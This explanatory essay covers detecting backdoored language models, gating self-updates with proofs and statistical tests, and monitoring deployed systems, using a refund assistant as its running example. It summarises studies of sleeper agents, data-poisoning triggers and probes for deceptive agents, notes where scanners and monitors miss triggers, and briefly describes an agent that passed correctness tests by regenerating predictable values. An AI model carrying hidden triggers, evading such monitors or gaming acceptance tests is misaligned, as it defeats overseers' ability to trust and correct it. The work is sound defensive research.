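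*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The result on clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Six models responded to a trigger by writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response. The scanner found a working trigger in most of them, but not all.

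To use the scanner, a tester needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour. The scanner assumes that the model memorised its poisoned examples, which may not always be true. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model.

A scanner that looks for trigger phrases also can't find a trigger that is a kind of task. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a publicly released trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models that gave biased answers whenever they were doing a particular task. The text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the biased content, but there was no trigger phrase to find. A refund assistant that misbehaved on every claim about a damaged sale item would probably pass such a scan too.

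Another scanner, BAIT, looks for a backdoor's response instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the start of the model's answer to a range of ordinary prompts. If one starting token leads to the same continuation on every prompt, that continuation may be the backdoor's response. The method assumes that the backdoor has a fixed response.

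### Looking at internal activity

A model may process a triggered prompt differently even if its answer looks normal. Anthropic tested this on the sleeper agents with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. To build it, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". If $h(x)$ is the list of activity values in a middle layer at the end of text $x$, the probe is the difference

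$$d = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”}),$$

and the score of a new prompt is the dot product $d \cdot h(x)$. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Building the probe requires access to the model's internal activity, but no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour.

This probe had an *AUROC* of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that would cause bad behaviour had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random one that wouldn't. When Anthropic tried it on a model without a backdoor, the method didn't separate the prompts. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached 95.3% on the sleeper agent, so the signal in that model was very easy to find.

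A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good detection rate when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting agents that falsify information, and the probe had an AUROC of 97.9%. It detected 56.8% of the falsified runs when the alarm was set to go off on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to 1%. For the refund assistant, even a 1% false-alarm rate would send about 1,000 honest requests a day to a clerk.

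A probe also can't find a trigger in advance unless a tester happens to include it in a prompt, but it can raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, before the model answers.

Haselhorst and colleagues partly get round this by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The clean model therefore learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the largest differences.

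On eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger differed from ordinary ones by between 7 and 205 standard deviations. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, which is more useful to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one backdoor, and even ordinary prompts about Harry Potter differed by six standard deviations. A tester could have found the subject from the ranking and investigated further. An arbitrary password has no related prompts to stand out in this way, so the method can't lead a tester to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the test prompts to be close to the triggers, and they report rankings rather than a false-alarm rate for clean models.

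This method could suit a system that changes every night, because the shop already has yesterday's version for comparison. When Haselhorst and colleagues followed a backdoor during training, the difference became noticeable within a few dozen steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. But if an attacker added the poison slowly enough, yesterday's version might already contain most of the backdoor, so the shop would need an older version it had reason to trust.

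### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. If the bank lacks the key and can only give the model inputs and look at its answers, no efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

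A stronger proof covers certain simple kinds of model. Even with all the weights and training data, a tester can't efficiently tell a backdoored model of these kinds from a clean one. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The stronger proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it rules out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal every backdoor.

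*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker less freedom by requiring the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for classes rich enough that a function's workings can be hidden.

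*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a still weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn to recognise a trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker can't plant a trigger rule this way if it is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this.

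These results are compatible because they concern attackers with different powers. A fraudster who can only send claims to the refund shop is closest to Kaneko's attacker. A company that supplies the shop with a trained model has much more control, like the firm in the loan example. Kaneko's result is also less helpful before a trigger fires, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which often come from investigating an attack that has already happened.

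### Does further training remove a trigger?

Further training can weaken a trigger but is not guaranteed to. Souly and colleagues tested this on a model with 6.9 billion weights that switched from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a short test of persistence can be misleading.

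They didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors persist when someone continues to train the model by gradient descent. An attacker may also keep adding bad examples to the shop's nightly training, unlike the clean training in these experiments.

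An ordinary update could also activate a planted trigger that didn't work before, much as Knight Capital's update activated its old Power Peg code. Suppose an attacker plants a phrase that adds 0.4 to the two-weight assistant's score. A damaged sale item scores 2 without the phrase and 2.4 with it, so the claim goes to a clerk either way, and a test of the phrase finds nothing. A later update then raises the first weight from 1 to 1.2. Without the phrase, the item now scores 2.2 and still goes to a clerk, but with the phrase it scores 2.6 and the assistant pays. This example shows that activation is possible without any new poison, but not how often it happens in real models.

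If the shop finds the same trigger in two successive versions, it also has to find out why. The second version may have inherited it through the weights, or both may have learned it from the same bad data. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several versions don't by themselves show that one passed the problem to the next.

### Do accidental faults look like planted ones?

Researchers have reason to expect accidental faults to resemble planted backdoors. Microsoft notes that harmless mistakes in building a model could also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Like accidental faults, planted backdoors can fire on inputs that nobody intended as triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. When Hughes and colleagues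 trained a model to treat phrases referring to Joe Biden as the trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

But planting a backdoor may leave signs that an accidental trigger wouldn't. Anthropic says that the strong signal in its sleeper agents could come from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple probes may work on sleeper agents because those models are too simple. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), misaligned models have a detectable signature specifically when they have an internal conflict, such as when they hide what they are doing. The two-weight assistant has no such conflict when it pays for a damaged sale item, because it is simply applying its weights.

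Haselhorst and colleagues provide a little evidence from models with no known planted backdoors. They looked for political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics differed by five standard deviations in one model but by less than one in the other, and the signal was weaker overall than for any of the planted backdoors. They also couldn't tell whether the developers had intended the behaviour.

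How closely accidental faults resemble attacks probably depends on the detection method. Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised bad examples, but the refund assistant's fault came from a night with no examples of sale items, so there would be nothing to extract. Comparing internal activity with an earlier version doesn't require memorised examples and seems more likely to work for accidental faults. Searching through inputs may also work better for accidents than for attacks, because a tester can systematically generate combinations such as damage and a sale price, but not an attacker's secret phrase.

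## What should an update have to pass before it is accepted?

Before accepting an update, the shop should test it on cases that played no part in making it. The update should do better than the versions the shop has already accepted and break none of the shop's absolute rules. Passing is good evidence that the update is an improvement, but not proof, because the shop often doesn't know the right answers, and losses too small for one night's test to detect can add up over hundreds of nights.

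### The oracle problem

A tester needs an *oracle*, some way of knowing the right answer. A calculator has an easy one, since the tester can do the sum another way. If a customer writes that a lamp works but hums, the shop may have to ask a clerk for the right answer, and two clerks may disagree. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs with no practical oracle "non-testable", and much of what people now ask of language models fits her description.

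Clerks are slow at writing an answer key, and they make mistakes. If a clerk needs three minutes for each case, a key for 1,000 cases takes 50 hours. If the key is wrong on 3% of cases, an assistant that makes no mistakes scores 97%. An update that corrects a mistake the clerks also make will look like a regression.

A test can also accept a bad update even when its expected answers are correct. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent asked to speed up a simple database. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the test's predictable values instead of storing them.

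Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three gaps that can lead to such a false acceptance. There is an *evaluation gap* if the test misses a breach of a written requirement, a *requirement gap* if the requirements leave out something people want, and a *model gap* if the assumed conditions differ from the real ones. A proof can close the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two are closed in a changing world, partly because people discover what they want by watching the system work. For example, the assistant might pay its first four-figure refund before the shop realises that it wants a person to approve large ones.

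### Regression suites and metamorphic tests

A *regression suite* is a collection of stored cases with agreed answers, which the shop runs on every new version. One case might be a claim for a damaged sale lamp, with the answer "send to a clerk". The two-weight assistant passes this case with its original weights of 1 and 1, and fails it with 2.58 and 1. The shop adds a case whenever it discovers a failure, so the suite catches old mistakes well but is much weaker against new ones. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen cases show no regression, by the rule of three, the regression rate could still be up to 0.3%, or 300 newly wrong decisions a day.

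A *metamorphic test* avoids the oracle problem by checking a relation between two answers, which doesn't require the tester to know whether either is right. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 1998. The shop is stricter with sale items, so one relation to check is that marking an item as bought in a sale should never raise its score. The tester copies a real claim for a damaged full-price item, changes only the price record, and compares the two scores. With the weights 2.58 and 1, the score rises from 2.58 to 3.58, so the assistant fails the test.

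The original weights handled sale items correctly, but they also fail this test, because the score rises from 1 to 2. The shop could therefore have found the weakness before the bad update. It could also have run the test on a day when nobody claimed for a sale item, since the tester creates the sale claim. But somebody has to think of the relation, and a consistently wrong assistant can still pass, as with Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test for arithmetic programs.

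### Acceptance by proof

The strictest rule is to accept only updates that somebody can prove are good. The two-weight assistant has four possible inputs, so the shop can prove that the weights 3 and −1 are right by trying every input. The scores are 0, 3, −1 and 2, and only the damaged full-price item scores above 2.5. A language model can receive more messages than anyone could list, so a proof would have to be based on its code and weights.

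Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies this rule to its own program. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, code, environment and *utility function*, a formula for its goal. One part of the program acts while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected utility than continuing the search. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) presents this requirement as a way to avoid bad self-modifications. According to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, the machine may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. A machine whose utility function rewarded correct refunds couldn't switch to rewarding fast ones merely because they are easier to achieve.

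The proof is reliable only if its axioms are correct. The shop would need to formally define an honest claim and describe its customers, and if that description were wrong, bad updates would still get through even with a valid proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same. Suppose the assistant pays a refund only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the payment is safe. Its proposed successor is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. To approve the successor in general, the assistant has to prove that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe.

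In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

Let $P$ be "this refund is safe". If $T$ could prove, for every refund, that its own proof of safety would be trustworthy, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every refund is safe, including the fraudulent ones. A sound $T$ therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, or that a successor that depends on them is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

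The parent can get around this by using a stronger formal system than its successor. If $T_1$ is $T_0$ plus an axiom that $T_0$ is sound, an assistant using $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T_0$. Repeating this step gives $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on, each allowing one more update. If the shop starts at $T_{3650}$, it can update the assistant nightly for ten years, but each version can prove slightly less than its parent, and the last one can't approve a successor at all.

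Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to avoid this countdown by treating the number of remaining steps as an unknown, so that parent and successor can follow the same rule. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that naive approaches to the problem can instead make an agent trust its successors too easily. Such an agent may put off an important task forever, because each version is confident that a later one will do it.

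Another approach uses probabilities instead of requiring certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own future probabilities in a precise sense. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

The most practical way around this is to keep the proof checker fixed and require the successor to submit a separate proof for each action or update. $T$ then proves each case directly, without having to prove its own soundness. The drawbacks are that the checker can't be improved and that good updates are rejected if they are too complicated to prove good.

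The Löbian obstacle only prevents general trust in a successor's proofs. It doesn't stop a system from proving particular facts about a successor, such as its answers to four inputs. For a refund assistant, the lack of a formal definition of an honest claim is a much more immediate problem.

### Acceptance by statistics

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof of improvement with a statistical test. Before the test, their system freezes the candidate and the current version and sets the acceptable chance of a wrong acceptance. It then draws fresh cases, runs both versions on them, and installs the candidate only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough.

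The shop's earlier update, which fixed 50 of 1,000 cases and broke 20, shows how the test works. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the 70 changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a breakage. The chance of at least 50 fixes would then be about 0.022%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the update improved accuracy, if the cases were fresh.

Wu and colleagues showed with an image classifier why an update should be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. Their first candidate correctly labelled 3,941 test images that the current model got wrong, and mislabelled 954 that the current model got right, so the system installed it. The second candidate scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent on the images used to choose it. But on 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool, it was right where its parent was wrong 401 times and wrong where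 its parent was right 405 times, so the system rejected it.

A statistical gate tests average performance, and Wu and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic failures in rare cases. The shop's update would pass even though the updated system still breaks the written rule by paying three claims for damaged sale items, so the shop needs a separate test for its invariants. The guarantee also assumes that the system can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of past attempts, so these have to stay outside the part that changes, as the fixed proof checker does.

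### How passed tests can add up to a decline

A test that tolerates a small loss can let a system get steadily worse. The shop might accept a slightly less accurate version because it runs faster, or because the test can't detect the loss. If two versions disagree on 7% of 1,000 cases, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the test could easily miss a half-point loss. If each version may be half a point worse than the one before, an assistant that starts at 90% accuracy could fall to 80% after 20 updates without failing a test.

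Medical statisticians use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline in effectiveness that can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this decline for diagnostic software. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients the software detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An acceptable update had to improve at least one measure and worsen neither by more than five percentage points.

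In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposed models improved for a while, then repeatedly declined and recovered. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| What each new model had to match | Steady decline | Declines and recoveries |
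|---|---|---|
| **No updates accepted** | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| **The last accepted model** | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| **The first model** | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| **Every accepted model, with an error budget** | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the steady decline, comparing each new model only with the last accepted one led to a loss of about seven points after about nine updates. Comparing with the first model instead prevented nearly all of this loss. But this rule worked badly when models improved first and then declined, because a model could be much worse than the best so far and still beat the first one. Under this rule, the software went through about 42 updates and ended five points below the level the stricter rule reached.

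The shop should therefore compare each update with every version it has accepted, not just with one audited version. Feng and colleagues combined such comparisons with a limit on errors, allowing an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run under this rule, compared with 79.0% under a policy that accepted everything.

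The stricter rule also failed in a simulation where the world changed so much that the better of two models one month was the worse one later. It ended at 63.3%, while the first model, left alone, reached 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for such conditions. The method learns from recent results how readily to approve updates, and the software can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the world changes by a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin. The refund assistant can already decline by passing a claim to a clerk. But the method needs new cases with right answers at every step, so it doesn't solve the oracle problem.

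### An error budget for endless updates

Testing every update at the usual 5% level isn't enough if the updates never stop. If 100 useless updates in a row each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. The shop can instead decide that the total chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful update must not exceed 5%, and divide this error budget among all future updates. Wu and colleagues' original method gave update $t$ the share

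$$\alpha_t = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many updates there are, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most 0.05. The shop must count every attempt, including failed ones, because otherwise it could keep submitting the same bad update until it passed by luck.

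The first attempt gets a share of about 3%, and the hundredth only about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Stronger evidence requires more cases. Wu and colleagues give a number that is always sufficient to detect a true improvement of $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_t)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

The next table applies this to an update that improves accuracy by three percentage points, with a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. The last column is a rough estimate for a test that counts only the cases the update fixes or breaks, assuming the old and new versions disagree on 7% of cases.

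| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Cases by the general formula | Cases for the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $3 \times 10^{-2}$ | 25,500 | 770 |
| **100** | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57,400 | 2,600 |
| **1,000** | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 71,600 | 3,400 |

The permitted error is 10,000 times smaller at the hundredth attempt than at the first, but the paired test needs only about 3.4 times as many cases. At three minutes a case, 2,600 cases would still take clerks 130 hours every night. A nightly gain would also usually be much smaller than three points. If it were 0.1 points and the same 7% of decisions changed, the hundredth attempt would need about 2.3 million cases, or 23 days of requests.

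A shop that tests only 1,000 cases a night will soon reject good updates. The earlier update's result, which had a 0.022% chance of arising by luck, would be enough on any of the first 11 attempts but not on the twelfth. The shop could combine a month's changes into one candidate, which would use up the budget more slowly and might produce a gain large enough to detect, but it would then have to wait longer for each improvement.

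The experiments don't yet show that a total budget is worth this drawback. In one set of 40-round simulations by Wu and colleagues, the budgeted gate accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 0.15% to 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for a gate that ran a separate 5% test each time. But nearly all of the second gate's extra mistakes were updates that made no difference, and the budgeted gate ended with lower performance because it rejected more good updates. A budget makes more sense where a single bad update could do serious harm, or where a system will go through thousands of updates.

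Wu and colleagues also prove that, if the budget is finite and the evidence from each test can only be so strong, the system will almost surely accept only a finite number of updates, though they can't say when it will accept its last one. Feng and colleagues avoid this halt by returning each test's share of the budget after a while, but their guarantee then no longer covers all time. They suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

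### When updates destroy the ability to learn

A system can also change itself so much that its test results no longer predict its performance on new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls the underlying conflict the *utility–learning tension*. A change may raise the score a system uses to judge itself while weakening the conditions that let it learn from limited data.

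Their argument depends on *capacity*, the variety of patterns that a family of models can fit. A standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For example, a model might answer yes wherever a curve is above zero and no wherever it is below. A straight line can match any answers at two points, and a polynomial of degree 999 can match any answers at 1,000. If the shop lets its assistant use a polynomial of that degree, a perfect score on 1,000 training cases is no evidence that it will get the next case right, because it could have matched random answers just as well.

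Suppose the system fits a polynomial curve and may raise its degree by one whenever this improves the fit. Each change looks harmless, but the system's capacity can grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that a system can be guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever mix of cases it faces, if and only if the set of all models it could reach has limited capacity. Limiting each model separately isn't enough, because a large collection of simple models can still contain one that fits almost any data.

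The proposed *Two-Gate* rule is meant to keep the system within this limit. A new version must belong to a family with a fixed capacity limit, and it must improve on separate validation data by more than the possible sampling error plus a margin $\tau$. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least $\tau$. If an assistant starts with a 10% error rate and $\tau$ is half a percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes, since by then no errors would be left. Under bio-creep, by contrast, 20 accepted changes could double the error rate.

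The theorem is more useful as a warning than as a test for today's language models. Nightly training changes the weights but not the size of the network, so its capacity stays finite. But a network with billions of weights has so much capacity that the guarantee would require far more cases than the shop will ever have. Such networks often work well on new cases anyway, for reasons that worst-case theory doesn't explain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem is more relevant to systems that keep adding tools, memories and code without limit. It also assumes that the mix of cases never changes and that the system can't weaken the two gates.

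*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training. Human corrections are also a finite set of examples, so a system whose capacity grows without limit may learn to satisfy them without applying them to similar cases. This is a plausible consequence of the theorem, but it hasn't been shown to have happened in any existing system.

### Reusing the test

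Good test cases are expensive, so the shop will want to reuse them. But if it keeps choosing versions by their score on the same cases, it will favor versions that happen to do well on those cases. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their mistakes on 1,000 test cases are independent. The best of them will score about 92.4% by luck. If the shop installs that one, it will believe accuracy has risen by 2.4 points, though it is still 90%.

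Reusing a test can inflate scores even more when each candidate update depends on earlier results. For example, suppose someone submits 101 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They then reverse every answer on the sheets that score below 50% and take the majority answer to each question. The majority answers will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other. An automatic updater can produce a similar false gain just by keeping changes that raise its test score.

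In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder*, a method for competitions in which many people submit models for the same hidden test. It announces a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a step of one point, a competitor who starts at 90% can see the best score rise at most ten times, however many models they submit. Competitors therefore learn almost nothing about the hidden answers from small lucky gains.

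The Ladder keeps the best announced score close to the true score even after very many submissions. It only partly solves the shop's problem, because it hides small real gains along with lucky ones and can't correct for differences between old cases and those of new customers. Feng and colleagues add that such methods can't be used to evaluate an update that relies on information missing from the old cases. If the new assistant uses photographs of the damage and the stored claims have none, the shop needs new claims with photographs to test it.

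The two statistical gates also allow some reuse of data. Wang and colleagues let a system use the same validation data many times if it fixes the family of models and the acceptance thresholds before looking at the data. Wu and colleagues allow new random draws from an old pool of cases once the candidate is frozen, but their guarantee then covers accuracy on that pool, not on future customers. Gong and colleagues warn that people or programs that revise the evaluator using outputs it has already approved may reinforce its blind spots.

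Reusing test cases doesn't always do much damage. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of serious overfitting to the public test scores. But an automatic updater can make many more attempts than a human team, so the shop should set aside some cases that it rarely uses and never uses to choose between candidates.

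### Rules for medical and high-risk AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to medical software in advance. The agency traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, and a significant change required a new application. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

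The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part should cover the data, the retraining method, the acceptance criteria and how updates reach users. The manufacturer can't release a change under the plan if it fails the criteria.

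The American law also partly protects against bio-creep. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare their product with the version from before any changes under that plan. This stops a series of small losses in one product from lowering the standard for the next. It doesn't limit the losses from one update to another within a plan, so the manufacturer's own test has to.

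The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk AI. A provider must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat this *conformity assessment* after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

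Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. One example is a system that trains on its own decisions as if they were correct.

These European provisions aren't binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A refund assistant probably belongs to neither group. For most of the listed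 uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company decides which future changes to permit and whether an update is among them.

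## How can an error be noticed while the system is running?

The shop can notice an error in its running assistant by monitoring the requests, the decisions, their results or the activity inside the model. Monitoring works well for errors that affect many requests but badly for errors with rare triggers, because the first sign of such an error is usually the failure itself.

Suppose a sale starts while the two-weight assistant still has the weights 2.58 and 1, and ten claims a day concern damaged sale items. A monitor on inputs could show on the first morning that customers are claiming for sale items again, but not whether the assistant handles those claims properly. A monitor on outputs could track how many claims the assistant pays. If it normally pays 60% of all claims, the daily total varies by about 155 through chance, so ten extra payments won't be noticeable.

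A monitor on outcomes checks whether each decision was right, but it needs a clerk's verdict or a customer's complaint. A monitor on internal activity, such as a probe, can raise an alarm before the assistant answers, but someone has to know which patterns of activity accompany mistakes.

### A running total of failures

The *cumulative sum* detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to notice that a failure rate has risen. Suppose the assistant normally fails on 1% of requests, and the shop wants to know if this rises to 2%. For each request that a clerk has labelled right or wrong, the detector adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 2% than at 1%:

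$$z = \begin{cases}\ln(0.02/0.01) \approx 0.693 & \text{for a failure}\\ \ln(0.98/0.99) \approx -0.0102 & \text{for a correct decision.}\end{cases}$$

The running total is

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n),$$

and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold $h$. About 68 correct decisions cancel out one failure. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good record doesn't delay the alarm when something breaks.

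The average wait for a false alarm is at least $e^h$ labelled requests. With a threshold of $h = 13.8$, that is about a million requests, and in practice the wait is usually much longer. Once the failure rate is 2%, the total rises on average by $0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0102 \approx 0.0039$ per request, so the detector takes about $13.8/0.0039 \approx 3{,}500$ labelled requests to raise an alarm. Halving the threshold would halve this delay but reduce the guaranteed minimum average wait for a false alarm from about a million requests to about a thousand.

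Labelling 3,500 requests would take about 50 minutes if clerks labelled every request immediately, but it takes three and a half days if they check only 1% of requests. By then the assistant has made about 3,500 extra mistakes, and the shop has updated it three times.

The detector also works best for the increase it was designed for. It raises an alarm after about 550 labelled requests if the failure rate rises to 5%, but if the rate rises only to 1.4%, the total still tends to fall and the alarm may not go off for a very long time.

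A new fault that affects one request in a million raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.0001%, which is too small a change for this detector to detect. A separate detector for that kind of failure doesn't help much, because it would need about 36 million labelled requests to detect a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Collecting them would take nearly a year, even with every request checked. If this kind of failure has never happened before, a single case is enough evidence, but the shop will wait ten days on average for that case and will already have paid the refund by then.

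### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop looks at the result once, at a time it chose in advance. If it looks every hour and stops at the first alarm, the chance is much higher. An *anytime-valid* test keeps the chance below 5% however often the shop looks.

One such test works like a bet. The shop starts with an imaginary €1. Each failure doubles the money, and each correct decision multiplies it by 98/99. If the true failure rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because

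$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{98}{99} = 1.$$

A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20. The shop can therefore raise an alarm when the balance reaches €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the failure rate is 2%, the alarm takes about 770 labelled requests to go off.

The logarithm of this money is the CUSUM total without the floor at zero, so a long good record delays detection. After 100,000 labelled requests at a 1% failure rate, the money would be so low that the test would need another 80,000 requests at 2% to recover. For a system with nightly updates, the test works better if the shop restarts it for each version. The shop could then have a false alarm about every 20 nights, so it might prefer to wait until the money reaches €1,000. That lowers the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000 a night,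 and detecting a 2% failure rate then takes about 1,800 labelled requests.

In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas used tests of this kind to monitor deployed models. Their method warns only of changes in the data that make a model's predictions worse, because many changes are harmless.

### Programs that miss their own failures

An agent that writes its own code could also write its own monitors. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well such monitors work. They had AI agents write programs to play the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo or the survival game Craftax, to run a simulated online service, or to compile a daily report from the applications in the AppWorld test suite. The agents tested and revised the programs until the programs scored well. For some programs, the agents were also told to write checks on the conditions the program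 relied on.

The programs then ran without the agents, in environments that the researchers had changed. For example, an action might have a different effect, or data might arrive late. The researchers kept only changes that left the task possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance over ten runs.

The table covers programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The "outcome rule" raises an alarm when a program's successes in a run fall below half their usual number. The "general monitor" learns the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when one leaves its range. The last column gives the share of cases in which the environment had changed and the program still worked, but the general monitor raised an alarm.

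| | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Needless alarms from general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaquest** | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| **Kangaroo** | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| **Online service** | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| **AppWorld** | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
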